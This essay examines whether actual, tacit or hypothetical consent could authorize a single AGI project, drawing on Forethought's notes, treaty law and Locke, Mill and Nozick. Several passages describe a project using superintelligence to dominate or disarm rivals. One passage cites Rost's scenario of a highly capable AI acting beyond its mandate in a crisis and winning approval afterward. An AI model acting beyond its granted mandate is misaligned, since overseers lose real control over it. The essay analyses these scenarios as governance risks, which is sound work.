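# Can consent authorize a single AGI project? Actual, tacit and hypothetical agreement

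## What the claim of consent is, and what it would have to show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work that people can do. A single AGI project would be one organization with a legal or practical monopoly on building it, whether a company, a government agency or a body run by several governments. Supporters hope that a monopoly would prevent a race between rival developers. Critics worry that whoever ran the project could end up with more power than any government has held. A supporter might reply with an old idea from political philosophy, that rulers may rule when the people under them have agreed to it. On this view, a project that had the world's agreement would wrong nobody by ruling. Whether that reply works depends on what counts as agreement and whose agreement the project would need.

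### From a monopoly to a world government

Plans for an international project generally require all frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable systems, to happen inside the project, according to *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a collection of papers and notes from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. (Forethought's own tentative plan, modeled on the satellite organization Intelsat, would put the United States in the lead.) Under that requirement, engineers in a country that never joined would be forbidden to build AGI, and somebody would have to stop them if they tried. So from its first day, before it had built anything, the project would be giving orders to people outside it.

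The project might later gain far greater power. Forethought's short note *AGI and World Government* (January 2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, one that governs in fact whatever its legal title. The note assumes that alignment is achievable, so that developers can get an AGI to pursue the aims they choose for it. Someone in the project then has to write those aims down in a constitution or a model specification (a document that lays out how a model should behave). No document covers every case, and people will want to amend it, so the obvious arrangement is to give the project's governing board the last word. The board would then control how the AGI and every later system the project builds behave.

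If AI systems take over the work of improving AI, progress could feed on itself, in what is known as an intelligence explosion. A large enough explosion would quickly take the project from AGI to superintelligence, giving it enough of a lead to dominate the rest of the world unless others checked it in time. Forethought suggests that the project might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very fast, disarm every other military without bloodshed, or keep rivals from building superintelligence by sabotage or persuasion. Forethought acknowledges that this is speculative. But if anything like it came about, the project would at some point decide what happened next for the world. Handing power back, for instance by publishing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), would be the project's choice.

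That moment matters more to the question of consent than the army does, because people who get a say only if their ruler grants one cannot easily refuse that ruler.

The likelihood of the outcome depends first on three features of the explosion that Forethought identifies: its speed, how long the fast progress can continue, and how far the project can manage without outside parties such as chip suppliers. Nobody knows these in advance, and the note concludes only that present evidence cannot rule out an explosion that is fast, sustained and concentrated.

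Whether the project would end up governing the world also depends on who runs it. A private company is the least likely to do so, because its home government starts with far more hard power, can watch what the company does and can seize it. A project run by one government has no stronger power above it at home, but other countries could still threaten war, or withhold essential parts for making chips, until they got access to the weights. A consortium of governments would be harder to check in this way, because it would have more force of its own, it might contain the whole chip supply chain, and fewer countries would be left outside to oppose it. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to justify the project by consent, because the form of project that collects the most agreement from governments is also the one that outsiders would find hardest to refuse.

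Forethought nonetheless prefers a multilateral project to a single-government one, because partner governments could resist if one of them turned authoritarian. The note describes its advice as weakly held and a work in progress. It also lists milder futures, including one in which bottlenecks slow AI down and competitors soon catch up. Any step in the argument could be wrong, but readers can judge the consent claim without settling how probable the whole argument is. Supporters who ask the world to accept a monopoly are asking it to accept this risk as well as the certainty of a ban on building AGI elsewhere.

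### How things stand in late 2026

No single AGI project exists. Several leading companies compete with one another, and their recent proposals for cooperation assume that they will continue to. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working on a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees American brokers (Digital Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further and proposed that the laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each step up. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should lie or who would check compliance. The proposal still offers a way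 to restrain AI that leaves several developers in place.

Governments have also made narrower agreements since October. The United States and 16 other countries endorsed the use of AI to speed up science (IANS, *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push*, 2026). In mid-November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). Days later President Trump said that he and China's leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" on AI, though KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that no details had followed. The two leaders also agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. The US Treasury secretary insisted that this did not affect the contest for AI supremacy (The Straits Times,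 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues against leaving AI in the hands of oligarchs, and a government that took his advice would hold much of what a national project needs. But this is one columnist's opinion, and a limited search of the news to the end of November 2026 turned up no official plan for a joint project to build AGI. Any claim of consent to such a project is therefore about a proposal. Nobody has lived under the project, so nobody can have agreed to it by doing so.

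### Power, legitimacy and authority

Forethought's argument is about power, the ability to get people to do things they do not want to do, which a mugger also has. A de facto government usually also keeps public order and has many subjects who obey because they believe it has a right to command them, but their belief does not give it that right.

Legitimacy and authority are moral ideas, distinct from power and from each other. Legitimacy is moral permission to use coercive power. Authority is a moral right to rule, which puts those under it under a duty to obey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* treats both as forms of "legitimate authority", but its example of a military occupation shows that the first can exist without the second. An army that occupies a territory after a just war may be morally justified in coercing the inhabitants, yet they may owe it no obedience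 and may even be justified in trying to escape its control. A duty to obey requires more than putting up with justified force. It is usually understood to be independent of the command's content, so that one must do the thing because the right body ordered it, even if one doubts that the order is wise.

Suppose the project learns that a laboratory in a country outside it is about to release a system that could kill millions, and sends people to shut the laboratory down. Many would agree that it may do so. But that permission does not by itself oblige the country's citizens to obey the project's next order, or the one after that. It is also unusual to claim authority over outsiders. A state normally expects obedience from its own subjects and only non-interference from foreigners, whereas a worldwide ban on building AGI would demand obedience from people everywhere.

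On one view, the project could earn authority through good results. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that the normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the second would better follow the reasons that already apply to him by accepting the first one's directives than by working things out for himself. If a single project were better than everyone else at avoiding an AI catastrophe, Raz's test might give many people a duty to follow its safety rules. The duty might not cover every person or every command, because it depends on what each person knows and on the kind of command. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it would also not establish a fundamental right to rule.

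A project could benefit people without having their consent. A stranger who mends a family's roof while they are away has done them a favor, but he cannot say that they hired him. Benefit and consent are easy to confuse in the case of AGI. Forethought defends a coalition of democracies partly on the grounds that going from one person in charge to a hundred million people represented is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only one more. This has some force as an argument about how much moral diversity a government would contain, and Forethought does not offer it as proof of consent. Anyone who did would have to explain how the several billion people outside the coalition had consented.

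### Three kinds of consent

Express consent is agreement given openly, as when a tenant signs a lease. Tacit consent is agreement given by conduct, or by silence where everyone understands silence as agreement. A diner who orders soup in a restaurant has agreed to pay for it, though she never said so. Hypothetical consent is agreement that people would give under stated conditions but have not given. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious accident victim may justify the operation by saying that the patient would have agreed had he been awake.

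Tacit consent is a kind of actual consent, so it belongs with the lease rather than the accident victim. The diner did something at a particular time, and by doing it she took on a debt. If she had only come in to shelter from the rain and a waiter had brought soup she never ordered, she would not have tacitly consented to pay, even if she liked the soup. The accident victim has agreed to nothing. There may be excellent grounds for operating on him, but they have to come from his interests or known wishes, and someone must explain why they are enough.

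In political argument, a speaker can easily shift from a claim about what people have done to one about what they ought to think. The speaker may begin by saying that people accept the project and, when someone objects that nobody asked them, end by saying that any sensible person would accept it.

### When consent binds, and whom

Agreement changes what others may do only if it meets certain conditions. Suppose a patient agrees to an operation on her knee. She has to do something that other people can recognize as agreeing, such as signing a form; feeling well disposed toward the hospital is not enough. She has to be able to refuse without facing unreasonable hardship, so her signature does not count as consent if the surgeon has threatened to withhold her insulin. She has to know roughly what the operation involves and what could go wrong. She has to be competent to decide, which rules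 out small children and people in delirium. Her agreement also covers only the knee operation, so a surgeon who removes her appendix as well does that without her consent.

An agreement to a single AGI project may fail each of these conditions. People may not be free to refuse if the project controls so much that life outside it becomes very hard. They may not be adequately informed, because, as Forethought concedes, nobody can yet say how fast or how concentrated an intelligence explosion would be. Scope may be the hardest condition to meet, because someone who agrees that one organization should build AGI has not thereby agreed to be governed by it, just as someone who signs up for electricity has not agreed to be governed by the power company.

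Even flawless consent binds only the person who gives it. My neighbor cannot bind me to a lease by signing one for himself. People can appoint others to agree on their behalf, but the appointment needs a justification, and if that justification is consent, it has to be the consent of the person represented. If 70% of the world's adults voted for the project, that could show the consent of the 70%. The others would be bound by consent only if they had agreed beforehand to abide by the result. A supporter may reply that majority rule binds the losers because it treats every voter as an equal. This is a serious position in political philosophy, but it is a theory of democratic authority that doesn't rely on the losers' consent. People not yet born cannot vote or sign anything, and Forethought observes that most beings with moral status do not exist yet.

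The classic argument for holding a ruler to so strict a standard comes from John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher. He held that everyone has an equal natural right to freedom, so no adult is by nature under anyone else's command. Rulers issue commands and require others to follow them. Doing this to people without their consent subordinates them to someone else and violates that right. On this view, authority requires consent. Many who accept the view add that the ruler must also be at least minimally just, since even universal agreement would not make a monstrous project acceptable.

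Those who rest authority on results can draw a reply from Locke. He thought that without government people would constantly violate one another's rights, because they would disagree about what those rights were and would have no impartial judge. If a reasonably just government protects everyone's freedom better than having no government would, it seems odd to reject it in freedom's name. Applied to AGI, the reply is that freedom is worth little to people whom a runaway AI has killed or enslaved. Defenders of natural rights answer that rights limit what one may do to a person, even to protect the rights of others. This is a general dispute in moral philosophy, and AGI does not resolve it.

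Another argument for consent fits an AGI project more closely. The philosopher A. John Simmons and others accept that people have duties to promote justice but deny that this obliges them to obey any particular institution that promotes it. Amnesty International, for example, has no right to demand dues from people who never joined, however admirable its work, because they can do their share through another body. Defenders of the state usually reply that a state also settles what justice requires between people who live together, by fixing the rules of property, exchange and crime, so a citizen who ignores those rules wrongs the neighbors who rely on them. An AGI project in its early years would resemble Amnesty more than a state, because people who want protection from dangerous AI could seek it elsewhere, perhaps through limits shared among several laboratories, unless the project could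 show that only a monopoly would work. If the project later grew into a world government and began to settle such rules itself, the defense of the state would begin to apply to it too.

An objection from the opposite side is that the standard proves too much. Simmons and Leslie Green conclude from it that existing states lack authority, because no state demands obedience of all and only those who have consented. On this objection, it is unfair to fault an AGI project for failing a test that France also fails. One reply is that the conclusion is less radical than it looks. People often ought to do what a decent state commands because the command is just, even if they have no duty to obey the state as such. Another reply is that supporters who say the project would rule by consent have chosen the standard themselves. They may drop that claim and defend the project by its justice or its democratic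 procedures, as people usually defend France, but if they keep it, they have to show that people consented.

### Five theorists sorted

People who appeal to "the social contract" often don't make clear which kind of consent they mean. In *AI and the Social Contract*, Chung and Schiff (2025) sort five of the tradition's best-known theorists by their use of express consent (which the paper calls "explicit"), tacit consent and hypothetical consent. The table below summarizes their classification.

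| Theorist | Express consent | Tacit consent | Hypothetical consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Hobbes | A founding covenant that authorizes the sovereign for good | Continued obedience, often from necessity | An early version: fearful but rational people would submit |
| John Locke | Joining a political society voluntarily | Use of public goods, with a right to leave | A limited role: reasonable people would accept a government that protects rights |
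| Jean-Jacques Rousseau | Taking part in making the laws | Not enough for legitimacy | Equal participation, which the general will presupposes |
| John Rawls | None (see below) | A marginal role | The central device: an impartial choice of principles |
| Robert Nozick | Voluntary association | Not resisting a protective association | No basis for legitimacy |

One entry departs from the paper. Chung and Schiff also list Rawls's imagined choice under explicit consent, as "counterfactual consent", which fits poorly with their definition of explicit consent as a clear, deliberate and documented agreement. Nobody has ever made Rawls's choice, so it belongs only in the last column.

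The paper is about AI in public administration, such as welfare and policing, so its finding that people rarely get to consent to those systems does not apply directly to a project that nobody has founded. Its sorting is still useful because it shows how little a supporter could take from all five accounts at once. For Hobbes, one founding act of consent is permanent and need not be repeated. But as Chung and Schiff observe, fear and necessity so dominate his account that agreement becomes hard to tell from forced submission. A campaign that told the world to accept the project or face extinction would invite the same complaint. Rousseau would not count silence as consent, and Nozick would object that a claim about what people would have chosen gives no one permission to impose the arrangement on them.

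### The order of the tests

Anyone judging the claim should first get the proposal stated, since nobody can tell whether consent is informed, or how far it reaches, without knowing what people are supposed to have agreed to. The next step is to examine claims of actual consent, starting with ratification, the act by which a state binds itself to a treaty, because it is the most familiar way of giving a project international standing. The question there is what a government's signature establishes about the consent of the people it governs. After that, one can look for direct approval by individuals, in a vote or by some other means, and then for tacit acceptance among those who never voted.

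The judge should turn to hypothetical consent only after actual and tacit consent have left somebody out. An investigator can check whether a treaty, a ballot or an act of acceptance exists. Hypothetical consent concerns what people would choose under imagined conditions, such as Rawls's veil of ignorance, where they pick rules without knowing who they will be. The answer depends heavily on how the theorist describes those conditions, and it takes a separate argument to show that it binds anyone. After considering hypothetical consent, the judge can ask whether a narrower mandate or later approval could repair what is missing. At each test, the judge should find out who has still not agreed and what the project proposes to do if they refuse.

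## Stating what people would be agreeing to

A person who says yes to "the project" could be agreeing to any of four things. She could be agreeing to bear the risk of building AGI at all, which on some estimates includes a sizeable chance that it kills her. She could be agreeing that nobody outside the project may build it. She could be agreeing that the project may choose its systems' goals and decide how to use those systems. Or she could be agreeing to obey the project afterwards, when it may have the power to give orders about almost anything. A ballot could combine all four into one question, and the people who voted yes might have had different ones in mind.

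### Four agreements

Hyams (2011), in *When Consent Doesn't Work*, describes consent as an act that changes rights. Someone who consents gives up a right, a freedom, or both. Giving up a right leaves another person free to do something, as when a patient tells the doctor to go ahead with an injection. Giving up a freedom gives another person a claim on the one who consents, as when an employee promises to turn up on Monday.

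People would give up something different under each of the four agreements. Accepting the risk means giving up a right not to be endangered. Accepting the ban means giving up the freedom to build AGI, which most people would never have used. Letting the project choose the goals means giving up a say in decisions that will affect other people's lives as well as one's own. Promising obedience means giving up freedoms that nobody can list, because the orders have not been given yet.

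Marta, a hypothetical inspector of fishing boats in Chile, has seen what happens when every boat races for the same stock, and she thinks the race to build AGI will end the same way. She would vote for a treaty that forbids anyone in Chile to build AGI and lets inspectors close laboratories that try. A pollster would probably count her as a supporter of the project, because she and the project's backers both want the ban.

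But Marta hopes that nobody builds AGI, so she has not accepted the risk. The ban protects her from a careless rival but not from the danger the project itself creates. Nor has she accepted the project's goals. If it goes ahead anyway, she wants a say in whether its systems may help governments watch their citizens. And if its board ordered Chile to hand over its lithium mines, she would think the board had exceeded its authority, just as the fisheries commission would if it ordered her to repaint her house.

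Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who has worked on AI safety for more than a decade, holds a position close to hers. In an interview on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he called for the United States and China to press the leading laboratories into a permanent ban on general superintelligence, while people keep building narrow tools for tasks such as protein folding. He would support the prohibition but reject the exception for the project.

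A supporter may answer that a ban can't last unless somebody builds AGI safely, so Marta can't have one without the other. If that is true, she has to choose between the whole package and nothing, and she may well choose the package. She would then have consented to it, provided she had been offered all of it. But the supporter can't infer that she accepts the package from her vote for the ban, because she might have preferred to risk the race. It also matters who left her with that choice. Hyams gives the case of a man who pushes you down a hole and then asks a million pounds to lower a rope. If the companies that ran the race also run the project, their offer to rescue Marta from the race looks a little like his, though the comparison is weaker for governments that had no part in the race.

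Agreeing to bear the risk of an AGI project is also different from agreeing to live under its rule. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy distinguishes outcomes in which everyone dies, or suffers so badly that they wish for death, from one in which people are safe and alive but decide nothing, like animals in a zoo. Someone could accept some risk of death or extreme suffering for the sake of new cures and still refuse to live without any say in decisions. Someone could also agree to let a board choose an AI's goals without promising to obey the board.

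### The complaint that nobody asked

People already object to the first of the four, bearing the risk. *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, a 2026 opinion essay in Truthdig, says that AI companies have never asked the public whether it wants their systems, and calls this a form of tyranny. The essay imagines a fertilizer company in Toronto whose chief executive announces that a new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would surely stop him. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, treats how far to go with AI as a question that humanity must decide. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, reports prominent researchers' argument that building superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent is an impermissible imposition.

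Truthdig criticizes competing companies, but its complaint also applies to a single project. Only one team would be running the experiment, and people outside it would still bear the risk without having given permission.

Requiring everyone's permission seems too strict, because people impose risks on one another without it every day. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and airlines fly over houses whose owners never agreed to it. If everyone exposed to a risk had to agree, one refusal could stop any power station, however large its benefits. If AGI would cure people who will otherwise die, refusing to build it would also have victims. But these points don't show that an AGI project may go ahead without anyone's permission. Driving is allowed under conditions that such a project might not meet. Pedestrians mostly benefit from roads, public law limits how people drive, and survivors of a crash can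 sue.

The complaint's force depends heavily on the odds of catastrophe. Someone who puts them at one in a million will think of aviation, and someone who puts them at one in four will think of the man in Toronto. For those in between, the complaint is perhaps most persuasive as a demand that a public body answerable to the people exposed approve the risk first. That approval would be a real safeguard, but anyone who voted against the risk would still not have consented to it.

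### What a person can know before agreeing

The odds are in dispute. Truthdig attributes to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, an estimate of 25% for the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, and to Elon Musk an estimate of 20%, though both figures are second-hand. Yampolskiy's estimate is above 99%. He explained on The Great Simplification that this figure expresses his belief that a controlled superintelligence is impossible, rather than a measurement, much as one would put the odds of building a perpetual motion machine at zero. A surgeon who quotes a 2% risk has usually calculated it from the outcomes of earlier patients, but there are no earlier AGIs on which to base an estimate.

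Experts also disagree about what the danger is. In a talk on why well-informed people differ so much over existential risk, Nielsen (2025) argued that the basic danger is the raw power superintelligence would confer, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. He thought people who find a rogue AI implausible have wrongly dismissed the whole risk. Whoever drafted a consent form for the project would therefore have to decide which hazard to describe before stating its probability.

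Disagreement alone does not prevent consent. A patient whose two consultants disagree can listen to both and choose. Yampolskiy's views on prediction raise a harder problem. Engineers can test an ordinary tool by listing the ways it could go wrong and checking each one. If the tool books flights, they can check that it never picks a departure after the day the traveler has to arrive. Nobody can write such a list for a system that does new physics, because nobody knows what it will invent. So, he argues, people cannot verify that a system is safe if they cannot predict what it can do. If people must also understand what they agree to, it seems to follow that nobody can give informed consent to such a system. More disclosure would not help, since the developers do not have the information either.

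This seems too quick. A beginner who plays a strong chess program cannot predict its moves, but she can predict that she will lose. People who know a system's goal can sometimes foresee the outcome without foreseeing the steps that lead to it. Yampolskiy would answer that nobody knows how to reliably give a superintelligence a goal, and he says he knows of no paper or patent that describes how to control one. Forethought's note on world government assumes that developers can solve this problem. But even if they can, Marta would still need to know which goals the project's board will choose.

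Consent can be valid even when people don't know the consequences. Hyams observes that people tend to treat consent as void when the other side has deliberately hidden something, not simply because information was incomplete. He gives the example of a company that sells farmers maize seed without telling them it will ruin their land within five years. Many would say the farmers never agreed to that. Similarly, a project that concealed bad test results could not claim anyone's informed agreement, but one that admitted it did not know the odds might have the consent of people willing to take the risk.

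Hyams thinks a consenting person does have to know what her act counts as consent to, unless her ignorance is negligent. Marta knows what she accepts when she accepts the ban. She could even accept an unknown risk, knowing that it was unknown. But if she accepted the project's goals and its later orders, she would not know what she was permitting.

Listing the project's future powers might not fill the gap, because its powers could grow beyond the list. Rost gives three reasons this could happen to an AI system far more capable than people that has a narrow role under a constitution, such as checking compliance with treaties. First, legislatures that see it do well in one field may give it another, each time by a proper vote. Second, the system may act beyond its mandate in a crisis, and if it succeeds, it will probably get approval afterwards. Third, the limits of a mandate are vague from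 the start, since problems such as finance and security overlap. The argument is theoretical, and Rost thinks better design might help, for instance an independent body to rule on where the mandate ends. Still, someone who agreed to the original list would not have agreed to the expanded one, even if every addition was lawful.

### Technology as an experiment on society

A different approach starts from the fact that nobody knows what a new technology will do. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of operating it to readily judge its benefits and risks from that experience. Putting it into use is then an experiment on society, even if nobody calls it one. The first rule for medical experiments on people is informed consent, and the engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland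 Schinzinger proposed applying the same rule to technology.

Van de Poel thinks this doesn't work. It may be impossible to find everyone the technology could affect, and requiring consent from each of them would give each a veto. This matters less in medicine, where the risk usually falls on the patient who decides. Similarly, someone worried about nanoparticles in sunscreen can choose not to buy it, but a nuclear meltdown would also harm neighbors who objected. The information a rational person would need may also not exist, whereas doctors generally know what could go wrong, even if they are unsure how often it does.

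Martin and Schinzinger anticipated part of this problem. Where nobody can identify the individuals, they would let a group representing people with similar interests and exposure give consent on their behalf. Van de Poel replies that requiring the group to be unanimous would give each member a veto again, and that it is doubtful whether agreement by a majority is still informed consent.

Van de Poel replaces consent with 16 conditions derived from the four principles common in medical ethics: avoid harm, do good, respect autonomy, and be just. Four of the conditions serve most of the purposes that consent served. The people exposed must be informed, a democratically legitimate body must approve the experiment, and those exposed must be able to influence it and to withdraw from it. Van de Poel includes the last two partly because he worries that collective approval could become a tyranny of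 the majority. Other conditions call for increasing the scale gradually, avoiding lock-in (when switching to another technology has become very hard), and reversing any harm or, failing that, paying compensation.

Van de Poel did not write with AGI in mind, but a single AGI project would have trouble meeting several of his conditions. Nobody can withdraw from a risk to the whole planet. A monopoly deliberately creates lock-in. The operators might not be able to increase scale gradually during an intelligence explosion, and nobody would be left to compensate after extinction. So a supporter who replaces informed consent with van de Poel's conditions adopts a standard that a democratic vote alone would not meet.

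His article also bears on when to ask for consent. It starts from a dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is young, people can still change it but do not know its effects, and by the time they do, it is often too entrenched to change. For AGI, this would mean that people could refuse only before they knew its effects. One answer is to ask more than once. In a project description on the website of 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, van de Poel traces the stalemate between supporters and opponents of new technologies to their shared belief that society introduces a technology in a one-off decision.

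### Surgery, marriage and constitutions

Supporters can reasonably reply that people agree to things every day without knowing how they will turn out. In 1967 Louis Washkansky agreed to the first human heart transplant, with no earlier patients' results to go by. Couples marry for better or for worse. The states that ratified the US Constitution could not have foreseen the Federal Reserve. If those agreements were valid, it is hard to see why ignorance of the future should rule out consent to an AGI project.

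The reply is right that people can consent without predicting the outcome. But in each of these cases, they know a good deal about what they are permitting.

Washkansky's surgeon had permission to replace his heart, but not to run his family's affairs afterwards. Washkansky himself bore the risk of the operation, and he was already dying. The operation was new, but the practices around it were familiar, and his relatives could have complained to a court or a medical board if the surgeon had been careless. He could also have changed his mind at any time before the anesthetic.

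Marriage is a less clear example because its scope is so wide. It helps the supporter's case today because neither spouse gets a general right to command the other, family law settles most of what they owe each other, and they can divorce. In England before 1857, a full divorce required an act of Parliament, and a married woman had little legal existence apart from her husband. In 1869, John Stuart Mill compared the legal position of wives to slavery. Few people today would say that a bride's consent justified that regime.

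Constitutions come closest to the project because they set up rulers. They also divide power among those rulers, set rules for courts and elections, and let later generations change the terms. Americans, for example, banned alcohol by constitutional amendment in 1919 and repealed the ban by another in 1933. But a constitution is a poor example of consent, because almost no one living under an old one ever agreed to it.

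A project's founders could try to copy these features by writing a narrow charter, setting up a court and giving members the right to leave. Whether that would work depends, as Rost argues, on whether outsiders can still judge and overrule the body they have empowered. Legislators can tell whether a central bank has hit its inflation target, and they can replace its governor. They might not be able to tell whether a project with superintelligent advisers was keeping to its charter, and Rost notes that a formal power to override is not enough if nobody has the practical capacity to use it. This worry is about what the project might become, and it has much less force while outsiders can still evaluate the project's systems.

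### Rule that cannot be revoked

Suppose people knew all this and still agreed to permanent rule with no way out. John Locke thought such an agreement would be void. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he argued that nobody can give away more power than he has. He held that people belong to God and have no right to destroy themselves, so they cannot give anyone else absolute power over their lives or become slaves by consent.

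Readers who don't share Locke's theology can turn to Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that we let people make their own choices because we respect their liberty. A man who sells himself into slavery gives up all later use of his liberty, so that reason no longer supports respecting his choice. Mill also doubted that people should never be free to withdraw from a contract, unless it was about money, though he added that someone who leaves a marriage still has obligations to a spouse and children who relied on it.

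Robert Nozick, by contrast, held that a free society would let a person sell himself into slavery. People also make irreversible choices all the time. A woman who gives her brother a kidney cannot have it back. But her brother does not acquire a right to her other kidney or to her obedience. The donation is irreversible but happens once, whereas submission to a ruler lets the ruler keep making new demands. Marta might therefore be entitled to take an irreversible gamble with her own life and still be unable to give up her right to refuse later orders.

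Hyams offers the other side a possible argument. He suggests that limits on what people can agree to, such as the supposed rule that nobody can consent to torture, make sense as protection against choices that almost never benefit the person who makes them. If that is the whole explanation, permanent submission to a project that really would prevent extinction might be an exception, since it could benefit nearly everyone. But people would have to know that the project would keep benefiting them long after they had lost the power to change it, and uncertainty about its later goals makes that very hard to know.

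The better reply for supporters is that constitutions bind people for centuries, and some contain terms that no parliament may alter. Germany's Basic Law, for example, prohibits amendments that would affect its guarantee of human dignity or its democratic principles. But such terms mainly restrain rulers, whereas irrevocable submission to a project would remove restraints on them. The Basic Law even provides for its own end, on the day a new constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. An arrangement can therefore last a long time and still be compatible with consent, but not if people lose every means of ending it.

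None of this rules out a powerful project with a fixed term, as long as somebody could still enforce the term when it ran out. Even if a person could give up her own freedom, which Locke and Mill denied, she could not give up her children's freedom.

### A checklist for the question

Whoever asks for consent to a single AGI project should write down the following before anyone answers.

1. The harms that people would be accepting, with the range of expert estimates and who holds them. Where nobody knows, the text should say so in those words.
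2. What the project already knows from its own tests, including results that count against it.
3. The alternatives, among them several regulated developers and nobody building AGI at all.
4. What exactly the ban prohibits, who enforces it and by what means, and why the project is exempt.
5. Who writes the goals of the project's systems, who can change them, and which uses are off limits even to the board.
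6. Which orders, if any, people outside the project would have to obey. If the answer is none, the text should say "none", so that nobody can later read a promise of obedience into a vote for safety.
7. How the project could gain a power that is not on the list, and whose fresh agreement that would take.
8. Who can stop the project, and whether they could still do it once the project has AGI and they do not.
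9. Whether a person may accept some of these terms and refuse others. If the terms come only as a package, the question has to describe the package, and Marta's vote for the ban does not count as a vote for the rest.

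## Ratification by states

If the project's founders had put every item on that checklist in writing, they would probably take the document to governments first, since states normally set up international bodies by treaty and each ratification would give the founders another endorsement to show doubters. There is a good case for this route. Few Canadians have read the constitution of the World Health Organization, yet hardly any complain that Canada joined without their agreement. A supporter may ask why a government that can commit its people to a health agency can't commit them to a single AGI project.

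### How a treaty binds a state

Most of the rules about treaties are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969, which the United States signed but never ratified, though it treats much of it as binding custom. Diplomats negotiate a treaty's text and the heads of their delegations sign it, but most major treaties bind a state only after it ratifies them through its own procedure. An American president, for example, needs the approval of two thirds of the senators present. Pavel (2025), in *The ethics of state consent to international law*, points out that a state therefore has to agree to the same treaty more than once and can refuse each time. The United States took part in negotiating the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, but never ratified it.

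A treaty enters into force on the terms it sets, often once a certain number of states have ratified it. A state can attach reservations that exempt it from particular rules, unless the treaty forbids them or they would defeat the treaty's purpose. For example, reserving the right to build AGI alone would almost certainly defeat the purpose of a treaty that creates an AGI monopoly.

Many treaties let members withdraw by giving notice, and the United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Members generally may not leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause, unless they meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law* cites the United Nations Charter as a treaty that states can't leave unilaterally, even though UN bodies keep making new rules under it. An AGI project on that model could treat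 a state's one ratification as agreement to orders that nobody had thought of at the time.

Ratification is among the best evidence that a state has agreed to a treaty. An official with the power to bind the state performs a public act, on a known date, after lawyers have read the text. Anyone who wanted to know whether the Netherlands had accepted a ban on training large models outside the project could look it up. The harder questions concern states that did not ratify and individuals, who do not ratify treaties.

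### States outside the treaty

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a state outside it unless that state consents. The state takes on a duty only if it expressly accepts the duty in writing (Article 35), but the parties may presume that it assents to a right until it indicates otherwise (Article 36).

Nine states could promise one another to build AGI only together, but their promise would not bind a state that had not joined, such as Brazil. India and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so their 1998 nuclear tests did not violate it.

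The nine could still put pressure on Brazil, for example by refusing to sell it chips. States may generally decide whom to sell chips to, within the limits of their trade agreements. If the nine threaten to stop selling, Brazil remains free to build AGI and go without their chips, whereas if they prohibit Brazil from building AGI, they claim authority over it. If they sabotaged a Brazilian laboratory, their treaty would give them no right to do so, and they would need some other justification, such as self-defense.

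International law has two ways around Article 34, though neither helps a small group of founders much. One is that a treaty rule can become custom if enough states follow it, and custom can bind states that never signed the treaty. In 1969 Denmark and the Netherlands tried to hold West Germany to a convention's rule for dividing the seabed, though West Germany had not ratified the convention. As Pavel recounts, the International Court of Justice accepted that a treaty rule could become custom, but it refused to bind West Germany because the convention was recent and far from universally ratified. The rules of a treaty among nine states would be much further from becoming custom.

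The other way is through the UN Security Council, whose decisions can bind every member of the United Nations. In 2004 the Council ordered all states to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. It could in principle order them all to stay out of AGI development, unless one of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) vetoed the order. Brazil would then have a legal duty to comply, and a supporter could say that Brazil had consented to that duty by joining the UN in 1945. But Brazil agreed then that the Council should keep the peace. This raises the problem of scope again, because that agreement may not cover giving one organization control of AGI, and it is harder to argue that it does after eighty years.

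### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) works out the plan modeled on Intelsat in enough detail to test, though its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

The project would have nine founding states. Five of them, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan makes chips that nobody else can, but the note leaves it out to improve the chances that China will join later. China isn't a founder either, on the assumption that the United States would not accept it. Other countries and the largest companies could pay to join as ordinary members, but the companies would get no vote.

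Members would put in money and promise not to train any model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a limit the project could change, without the project's approval and oversight. In return they would get a share of the profits, some influence over decisions and the right to buy the best chips. The project would hire one or more companies to do the work and would eventually build superintelligence.

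A country that did not join would still be "in good standing" if it kept below the limit and did not attack members. It would receive some of the profits, paid access to certain models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country not in good standing would lose these benefits, and members would cut it off from all trade related to AI.

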